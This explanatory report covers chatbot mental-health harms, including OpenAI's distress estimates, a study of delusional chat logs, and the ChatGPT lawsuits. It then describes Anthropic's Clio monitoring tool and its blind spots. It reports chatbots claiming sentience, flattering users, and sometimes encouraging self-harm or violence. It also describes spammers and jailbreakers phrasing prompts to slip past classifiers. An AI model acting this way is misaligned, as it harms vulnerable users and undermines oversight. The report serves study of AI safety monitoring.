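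A conversation can also do harm even if a grader who read each reply alone would have little reason to fail any of them. OpenAI gives the example of a person who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as play, ask friendly, curious questions and subtly reinforce the idea.

### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). heise online's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions* noted that OpenAI had announced safety improvements similar to those in the post in the preceding weeks, but without usage figures.

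| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide | Emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users counted | Possible signs of an emergency | Explicit signs of potential planning or intent | Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT |
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| People a week, at 800 million users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
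| Fall in replies below OpenAI's standard in recent use, against GPT-5 of August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as clinicians rated them, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on OpenAI's difficult test set, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

OpenAI reported percentages of users, so the number of people in each category depends on how many used ChatGPT. The company claimed over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' motion filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), and more than 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, the first category included 560,000 people (0.0007 × 800,000,000). Using 700 or 900 million instead gives 490,000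 or 630,000. Those two user counts give a range of 1.05 to 1.35 million people for each of the other two categories.

OpenAI's guide to mental health symptoms includes milder signs such as isolated delusions, but the 0.07% covers only possible emergencies involving psychosis or mania, so it may leave out people with a single fixed false belief. The 0.15% for suicide counts only explicit signs, whereas the 0.05% of messages also includes implicit ones. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Adding the three shares together would count some people more than once, because the categories overlap.

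These are also weekly figures. The yearly total is not much higher if the same people return every week, but it could be many times higher if different people appear. The figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic without it, and some may have received good advice. Estimating harm would require knowing how often the replies were bad, but OpenAI published only the percentage by which bad replies had fallen. If ChatGPT handled a hypothetical 1% of the suicide cases badly, that would be 12,000 people a week.

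More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed over 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How good that agreement is depends on what share of replies they called undesirable, which OpenAI did not report. If raters call half the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the midpoint of the reported range, 74%, is well above that. If they call only a fifth undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 74% is only slightly better. The agreement was also about the quality of ChatGPT's replies, so it doesn't show that the company had correctly identified which users were in distress.

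OpenAI had no release tests for delusion or dependence when it launched the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on tests created after the launch, that version scored 0.273 out of 1 for mental health and 0.507 for emotional reliance. Tests for self-harm did exist at launch, and the same version scored 0.874 on messages expressing intent and 0.805 on requests for instructions. OpenAI had tested for the better-known danger and missed the others, as it had missed sycophancy in April. It has since added both new tests to its standard pre-release checks.

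### Why a rare condition is hard to count

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates significantly. When a condition is rare, almost everyone a classifier examines does not have it, so a classifier with even a tiny false alarm rate will wrongly flag many people.

Suppose that 560,000 of 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier correctly flags 90% of them, or 504,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of all other users, that adds about 799,000 people. The total is then 1.3 million, more than twice the true number, and 61% of the people flagged show no such signs.

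The same reasoning works backwards from a published share. Let q be the share of users that the classifier flags, s the share of real cases it catches, f the share of unaffected users it wrongly flags, and π the true share. Then

q = sπ + f(1 − π), and so π = (q − f) / (s − f).

The table applies this to a flagged share of 0.07%, with invented error rates.

| Real cases caught | Unaffected users wrongly flagged | True share | People, of 800 million |
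| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | none | 0.14% | 1,120,000 |
| 90% | none | 0.078% | 620,000 |
| 90% | 3 in 10,000 | 0.044% | 360,000 |
| 90% | 6 in 10,000 | 0.011% | 89,000 |

Raising the false alarm rate by 6 in 10,000 lowers the estimate from 620,000 people to 89,000. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compared this to screening for a rare disease. It did not publish its rates of false positives or missed cases, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for them. The true numbers could be well above or well below the published ones.

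Errors also accumulate if a company classifies messages one at a time and counts every user with at least one flagged message. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless messages would flag about 0.05% of users who send 50 messages a week, enough to account for most of the published 0.07%. Heavy users would be more likely to be counted simply because they send more messages.

Reviewers can find the classifier's false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations. To find the cases it missed, they must read unflagged conversations, which takes far longer. If the missed cases made up 0.07% of users, reviewers would have to check about 4,300 unflagged users for a 95% chance of finding one, and about 140,000 to find a hundred.

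### No earlier figures, and a company that graded itself

OpenAI did not publish the percentage of users showing signs of psychosis for any earlier period, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it rose while GPT-4o was the default model or had always been about 0.07% as the user base grew. OpenAI observed that such symptoms occur in every society, so we should expect some among hundreds of millions of users. But that doesn't show that ChatGPT has no effect on how often they occur. Monthly figures would not prove that ChatGPT causes symptoms, though a jump after a particular update would be strong grounds for suspicion.

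OpenAI's best defence is that its methods were still changing, so old and new figures might not be comparable, and it warned that future figures might not be either. This is a fair reason for caution, but OpenAI must have compared replies before and after its October update to claim a 65% fall, so it could presumably have published at least the starting level. Its February 2026 update gave a new total of weekly users but no new percentages.

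OpenAI also wrote the guides that define a good reply, trained the model with them, and used them to score it. Outside clinicians provided a partial check by rating replies themselves, though OpenAI had recruited them, and members of the same network had also written ideal answers for the company. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining poor replies, the combined fall should be at least 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). The clinicians, who compared the October model directly with GPT-4o, found a fall of 39%, about half as large. They saw especially hard conversations and may have applied a different standard, so the two results don't contradict each other.

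The jump from 27% to 92% on the mental health test exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a tenth of all prompts, independently of each other. On a test made only from the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. The October model probably did improve a great deal, since bad responses also fell in live use.

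### What users' own chat logs contain

Outside researchers could ask users for their conversations, though they could not run a classifier over OpenAI's traffic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The Stanford-led team could check some accounts against journalists' investigations of the same cases. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

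The team, which included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots write, such as claims of sentience or expressions of romantic interest. A language model from Google applied the codes to every message. In a check on 560 messages, it matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. After allowing for chance, its agreement with them was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the raters' agreement with each other (0.61).

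Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Every user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed a romantic or platonic bond with it. The chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of its messages, and in 37.5% it described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

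Moore and colleagues class more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic in their results, but give the figure as more than 80% in their introduction. Both figures depend on a broad definition of sycophancy that includes summarising what the user has just said. Such summaries accounted for 36.3% of chatbot messages, and good listeners make them too. The claims of sentience and cosmic importance are more worrying, because they encourage particular false beliefs.

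Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The researchers suggest that such messages may keep people talking, or that safeguards against them may weaken as a conversation goes on. The data fit both explanations and a third, that people who are already absorbed write more and bring up love and consciousness more often.

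Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven messages. They did worse with the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others, discouraging violence in only 16.7%. The paper gives the share in which they encouraged violence as 33.3% in a chart but 17% in the text. With so few messages, one or two people's conversations could account for much of either result.

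These counts also illustrate the problem of rare conditions. The automated annotator flagged 81 messages as suicidal and 133 as violent. Two researchers read them all and rejected 12 of the suicidal flags and 51 of the violent ones. Without this review, the count would have overstated violent thoughts by 62%, even though the team had set a strict threshold for these codes. The count still excludes messages that the annotator missed.

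Because the study recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them, it can't show how common such conversations are, and it has no comparison group of heavy users who weren't harmed. Its logs are valuable because they include the chatbot's replies over hundreds of messages, detail that is missing from OpenAI's percentages of users who showed signs of psychosis. The logs also include some conversations with GPT-5, in which Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions, but there were too few of these conversations to compare the two models.

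### The lawsuits up to December 2026

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Five of the first eight cases, including the Raines', concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In February 2026 the San Francisco court combined twelve cases into one proceeding, over the Raines' objection, and paused them until a judge could take charge. Judge Ethan Schulman later took over and in August appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. Microsoft is also a defendant.

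By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families rely on strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. In the Raine case, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI argues that it provides a service, to which those stricter rules would not apply. It has also asked the public to reserve judgment, because first filings often leave out much of what happened.

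The suit behind that headline concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations, and that when he expressed suicidal thoughts in late March, it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so Mathias was presumably using one of the newer models that the company considered safer. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental illness. No court has tested these claims yet.

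A separate federal case concerns a murder-suicide. The judge let it continue alongside a related state case because the state proceedings might not resolve the federal case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In that ruling, the judge did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight other states in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. They also allege that it released models without enough safety testing, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users into spending more time with ChatGPT. If OpenAI has to hand over internal records in these cases, they may reveal more about what it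 tested than its system cards do.

### Safeguards added since the Raine lawsuit

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and a system for passing sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By late September the company was testing this system, and ChatGPT could switch models for a single message and then switch back, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). Switching helps only if the system recognises the message as sensitive. OpenAI has since acknowledged that signs of risk can be subtle or spread across many ordinary messages, and in 2026 it introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. In OpenAI's own tests of everyday chats, users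 had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not delusion or dependence unless those lead to a threat of harm.

OpenAI also changed its tests. In October 2025 it assembled long conversations, based on real situations, in which a model was especially likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable. By February 2026 it was developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These tests can catch failures that single-reply tests miss, but a simulated user who follows a script for an hour still poorly represents someone who has confided in ChatGPT for six months.

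Other safeguards bring in another person. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive a warning if OpenAI detects serious distress. According to OpenAI's Japanese-language announcement (2026), adults have been able since May 2026 to name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm. The human review makes sense because classifiers produce many false alarms when real cases are rare. But people have to set the feature up themselves, and Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis may struggle to do so.

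In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it said would add protections for young users, while it faced a string of lawsuits over harm to young people (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18 (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 2026). ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but some other protections failed and a few had become worse.

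Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parent. This sample is too small to estimate how often alerts fail in real use, and OpenAI's systems may treat a new account differently from one with a long history. But explicit statements like these should be easier to detect than scattered signs in a months-long conversation.

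## Clio, a system that finds patterns of use nobody had specified

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), a tool that sorts large samples of conversations with Claude into groups by subject and gives each group a title. Staff can then scan the titles for uses they had not thought of. Ten months later, OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis, but it could do so only after deciding to look for them.

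Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, which draws on interviews with the team behind Clio, describes the tool's search for patterns nobody had specified as a "bottom-up" approach to safety. In a "top-down" approach, developers start with a known abuse, such as spam, and train a classifier to recognise it. By 2026 Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio processes a conversation

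Suppose Rosa Lind owns Lind's Loaves, a bakery with five employees in a small town. She asks Claude for keywords that would help the bakery's website appear higher in Google's results, and then asks for a shorter list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes five stages that her conversation would go through.

Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of the conversation. Simple code can compute some of them, such as the number of messages. For others, a small Claude model reads the conversation and answers a fixed question, such as what the user's overall request was. The model is instructed to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names and other proper nouns. For Rosa's conversation, it might write that the user asked for search keywords for a bakery's website.

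Another model then converts this summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so Clio can treat them as neighbouring points in space. It groups the points by k-means clustering. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Each repetition reduces (or leaves unchanged) the total squared distance between the points and their centres,

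Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and cᵢ is the centre of its group. Rosa's request would probably land among similar requests from florists and plumbers.

Conversations do not fall into naturally separate groups, so the boundaries between clusters depend on k, the number of clusters. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample but keeps the values secret, because a spammer could use them to work out how much activity they could generate without it forming its own cluster.

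Next, a larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from each cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside it, to identify what sets the cluster apart. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. Rosa's cluster might get the title "Generate search keywords for small business websites". Its instructions are to assume neither good nor bad faith and to name harmful subjects plainly, because a vague title would be useless for monitoring.

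A large sample can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category and renames the category to fit its contents. The number of clusters shrinks by about the same ratio at each level. With L levels, the ratio is

(number at the top / number at the bottom)^(1/(L − 1))

With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, each level has about a tenth as many clusters as the level below, so the middle level has about 100. Rosa's cluster might belong to "Improve websites' search rankings", which might in turn belong to "Create marketing content for businesses".

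Finally, analysts explore the clusters as a tree or on a map that places similar clusters close together. They can colour the map by language, growth or safety score. An analyst who clicks on Rosa's cluster sees its title, its size and the languages people used, but nothing about Lind's Loaves.

Each stage discards detail and sometimes introduces an error. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of exchanges with OpenAI's models. One user wanted a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing, but the subject appeared in the summary as "digital marketing". This error was harmless because the conversation was still grouped with other requests for social media captions, but an analyst who sees only clusters could not have noticed it.

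### Privacy, and the version without all the protections

Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

1. The model that summarises a conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that describes a cluster has the same instructions to omit private details.
4. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

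If the summary of Rosa's conversation mistakenly kept the bakery's name, the model that writes the title should still leave it out. If she had asked about her bakery 200 times from one account, those conversations should not appear as a cluster, because a cluster must include a minimum number of accounts.

Anthropic tested Clio's privacy layers with an automated auditor that grades text from 1, which identifies an individual, to 5, which identifies nobody. A score of 3, for text that might narrow the person down to a few thousand people, counts as acceptable. About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After summarisation the share fell to about 1.5%, and no cluster description scored below 4. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained fictional private details that the researchers had inserted.

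Tamkin and colleagues describe this as an audit of 5,000 conversations, but their list of runs gives 25,000 for the privacy test. The difference matters because the test's final stage judged clusters of conversations. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size assumed in the paper's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations make 50 clusters. If none of the 50 failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. With 25,000 conversations, or 250 clusters, the limit would be about 1.2%.

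Clio also lacks a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about any one person. Such guarantees are difficult to apply to free text. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several of Clio's privacy layers could miss the same private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's output.

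For safety investigations, Anthropic drops two of the four layers, the minimum cluster size and the cluster audit, and can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio", which only a small number of authorised staff can use. Dropping the minimum makes sense for finding abuse, because an ordinary run would omit three people committing fraud from three accounts. But the strong privacy results apply to the research version, not the one Anthropic uses to look for rule-breaking.

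### How accurate Clio is

To test the whole process on conversations whose subjects they already knew, the researchers chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered these, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and more than 92% in every language.

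On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%, which is the more relevant figure for a safety tool. The researchers attribute part of the fall to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which affected the summaries and the quality of the artificial conversations. Some categories also overlapped.

Even so, both figures measure an easier task than discovery, because Clio received the broad categories in advance. In a separate test, Clio had to create its own categories. The researchers judged the results by eye and found most of them sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst looking for political manipulation might never open a category with that title. The categories were also large, averaging about 1,000 conversations each,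 so neither test shows how well Clio finds a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

People also checked the stages separately. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Half of the 200 came from ordinary conversations and half from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. When a conversation included a harmful request, the summary tended to focus on it. This bias is useful for safety work but would distort a study of ordinary use. In a review of 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

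Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at the prices of the time, including $45 for extracting facets. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day could process them all for about $4,900 a day. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) per conversation, so the months-long exchanges in the ChatGPT lawsuits would cost far more. Still, cost is no longer a good reason for a large developer not to examine its production traffic.

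Anthropic's main study of ordinary use covered one million conversations from October 2024. Web and mobile app development accounted for over 10% of them. Clio also produced thousands of small clusters on subjects from dream interpretation to crossword clues.

### Abuse spread across many accounts

In late September 2024 Anthropic discovered a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper. Many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic, but no single conversation broke the company's rules.

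Anthropic already had spam classifiers and lists of words that spammers use, but the people running the accounts appeared to phrase their prompts to avoid them. The accounts formed what Platformer describes as an island on Clio's map, away from the more popular subjects. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, which the rules forbid, and removed them. The abuse was generating keywords for free across a large number of accounts. Miles McCain, one of Clio's developers, told Platformer that generating keywords for a blog is fine.

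A pre-release evaluation could not have caught this, because nothing was wrong with the model's replies. If a tester asks for keywords and gets a list of keywords, the model passes. Adding more prompts to the test would not help, and neither would a perfect classifier that reads one conversation at a time, because detecting the problem requires comparing accounts.

Another large cluster consisted of sexually explicit role-play from many accounts, all of which used the same complicated prompt structure. Each of these conversations did break Anthropic's rules, but the company does not usually remove an account for one such violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In a third case, Clio revealed heavy traffic from several accounts whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

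Some of these groups used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but Clio could still group them because it compares meanings. In each case Clio supplied only a lead, and authorised staff then examined the accounts. Anthropic said it took no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone.

Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts or conversations in any of the three cases, or how long the abuse had lasted. The cases are good evidence that clustering can expose coordinated misuse, but without those figures they are little help in estimating how much of it there was. The harms were also fairly mild. Spam makes search results worse and resale costs the company money, whereas the failures in long ChatGPT conversations may have contributed to deaths.

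### Computer use and the 2024 US election

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected unfamiliar risks. In October 2024 it released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The company had red-teamed this ability before launch but did not believe it could anticipate every danger. It ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability, then adjusted its safeguards and acted against some accounts based on the results. Tamkin and colleagues do not name any new type of harm found this way.

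Anthropic built a companion system to Clio for the same launch. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain that one click on a website could be part of a legitimate test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Unlike Clio, which compares many users, their system summarises each interaction and then typically summarises hundreds of those summaries for a single user.

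The companion system had a list of harms to look for and instructions to flag anything else that was plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. These attempts were presumably tests, because the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues had seen by February 2025, apart from the activity of known red-teamers, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. If so, they show that the system could detect a harm that was not on its list, but not that real users were trying to buy materials for explosives.

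For the US election, Claude selected conversations with any connection to American politics or voting, and Clio then clustered them. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related use made up less than 0.5% of all use across its products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. In about two-thirds of the election conversations, users asked Claude to explain or analyse politics. Most violations of Anthropic's rules involved ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

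Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, including warnings, but did not say how many began with Clio. Before the election, the company had worried about large disinformation campaigns and had run more than a dozen rounds of tests with outside experts. The monitoring suggests that such campaigns were not a major use of Claude, though a small, careful one could have gone undetected.

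That summer, France called a snap election, which no test set could have included. Claude's training data ended in April, so it could not give the correct dates. Anthropic responded by making the cutoff clearer to the model and its users, but it does not credit Clio with finding the problem.

### Finding a classifier's mistakes

Clio can also help reviewers find harmful conversations that a classifier misses. They can start with the clusters that look harmful instead of reading unflagged conversations at random.

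Tamkin and colleagues had Claude give each of 500,000 conversations a concern score from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (in need of immediate review). For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's existing classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. Squaring it gives 0.50, so one measure accounted for about half the variation in the other. The clusters of interest were those where the two measures disagreed.

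A high concern score with few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing violations. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked Claude to translate it, although Anthropic's rules prohibit that too. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages do not measure how often Claude produced the prohibited material, since it may have refused.

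Many flags with a low concern score appeared to be false positives. Requests for help with résumés triggered the classifiers, probably because résumés contain personal details and Anthropic forbids using Claude to track or target people. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions about security, which resembled hacking, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game. Platformer describes some of these cases as refusals by Claude, whereas the paper describes them as classifier errors. Platformer reports that Anthropic's safety team refined the classifiers after learning of the Dungeons & Dragons problem.

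For this comparison, the researchers treated the concern score as the correct answer. They had some grounds for this, since rankings of 200 conversations by Claude's scores and by people's scores had a correlation of 0.84. But the method reveals a mistake only when Claude and the classifiers disagree. If both rate a new kind of fraud as harmless, its cluster will have a low score and few flags, and will look like a harmless cluster.

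### What clustering misses

Clio averages concern scores across each cluster, which can hide rare cases. If 99 conversations in a cluster score 1 and the last scores 5, the average is 1.04. That cluster would not appear in Anthropic's published chart, which left out every cluster below 1.75 for readability. The cluster's title would not reveal the case either, because Claude is told to describe most of the summaries in a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, however serious. To find one, a developer has to run classifiers on individual conversations or investigate the account.

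Clio also cannot determine what a user intends. Rosa and a spammer could send identical requests, and only the spammer's other accounts would reveal the scheme. If someone divides a harmful job among several companies' models, each company may see only requests that look innocent. Clio cannot observe what happens after the chat either, such as whether a user sent the misleading email that Claude helped to write.

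A Clio run that finds no harmful use does not prove that there was none, because a summary may omit the important request, a cluster's title may be too broad, or users may have disguised what they were doing. Anthropic recommends using Clio alongside other methods and treats its output as preliminary.

Clio can find patterns that nobody specified in advance, but someone must still decide what Claude extracts from each conversation, and that choice limits which patterns Clio can find. If Claude summarizes what the user requested, Clio will group conversations by request. It would then put a candid reply to a bad business plan in the same cluster as a flattering one. If OpenAI had run such an analysis on ChatGPT in April 2025, it might well have missed the sycophancy.

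A badly worded question can also put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and researchers will have trouble noticing because they cannot read the conversations. Anthropic's own teams revise their questions many times over several weeks. In 2026 the company found that this was harder for the outside researchers it had given limited access. Some of their questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

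### Later studies of Claude's replies

Anthropic has since used Clio to examine how Claude behaves as well as what people ask of it. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, April 2025) looked for the values Claude expressed, defined as considerations about what is good or important that guide a reply. The study began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment rather than mostly factual answers. Claude identified 3,307 values in these conversations. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, each in about 23% of conversations.

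A few rare values were the opposite of what Anthropic had tried to teach, including "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Each occurred in less than 0.16% of the 308,210 conversations, and most in about 0.01%, or roughly 30 conversations. A random sample of 1,000 would probably have contained none of them. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary of the study, suggests that most came from jailbreaks, in which users word their prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers passed the possible jailbreaks to the company's safety teams. Neither the study nor the summary reports how many were real or what the teams changed.

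Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time, but Claude extracted the values from its own conversations and may have been inclined to see helpfulness in them. The method also requires a lot of production traffic, so Anthropic cannot use it to approve a model before release.

The study left open whether Claude was being sycophantic when it repeated users' values. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in 20.1% of cases. Repeating someone's concern for honesty may be good listening or flattery, and counting values does not show which. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic compared three models across 20 languages and arranged the values along four axes. The Decoder pointed out that the axes explained only about 15% of the variation that remained after accounting for task, topic and the user's values.

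Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy directly. The company took one million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An automated grader assessed whether Claude would push back, keep its position under pressure and give only deserved praise. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

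Anthropic concentrated on relationship guidance because it had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere. Across all guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which the user did not. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was at fault after hearing only one side, or helped users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

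The company turned these patterns into artificial conversations for training its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue from the earlier model's replies as if they were its own, which made it harder to change course. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

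If that test included failures by Opus 4.6, it would have favoured the newer model, just as OpenAI's test of difficult mental health conversations did. Anthropic also made other changes between the two models and did not train a version without the new data, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from what it learned in production.

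## Outside researchers' access to Claude usage data, and the dispute over privacy

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use Clio to study their own questions about Claude's production traffic. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May without seeing any of them. Anthropic (2026) announced the pilot in August and believes it is the first time outsiders have run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

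### Who chose the questions and who checked the answers

The groups wrote their own research questions. Anthropic's staff helped them phrase the questions in a form Clio could use, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran Clio on its own servers, at its own expense, and gave the groups only the clusters and counts. By contract, Anthropic could review the work for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups were otherwise free to publish, even if the findings were inconvenient for Anthropic.

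Anthropic still decided who did the research and which users it covered. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that it chose groups it already knew and trusted. For METR, which studied the programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Across the studies, it left out customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and those who reach Claude through its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. The studies therefore can't reveal harms in those products, which are also the ones Anthropic is least able to test before release.

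Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description. They left most descriptions of misuse in place, but altered or removed those that revealed how users had got around Claude's safeguards. These changes affected 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations, and Anthropic explained each one to the researchers. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions, because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made the clusters misleading. After the groups drafted their papers, Anthropic asked them to correct some of their descriptions of Clio's methods.

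### What the Stanford team found

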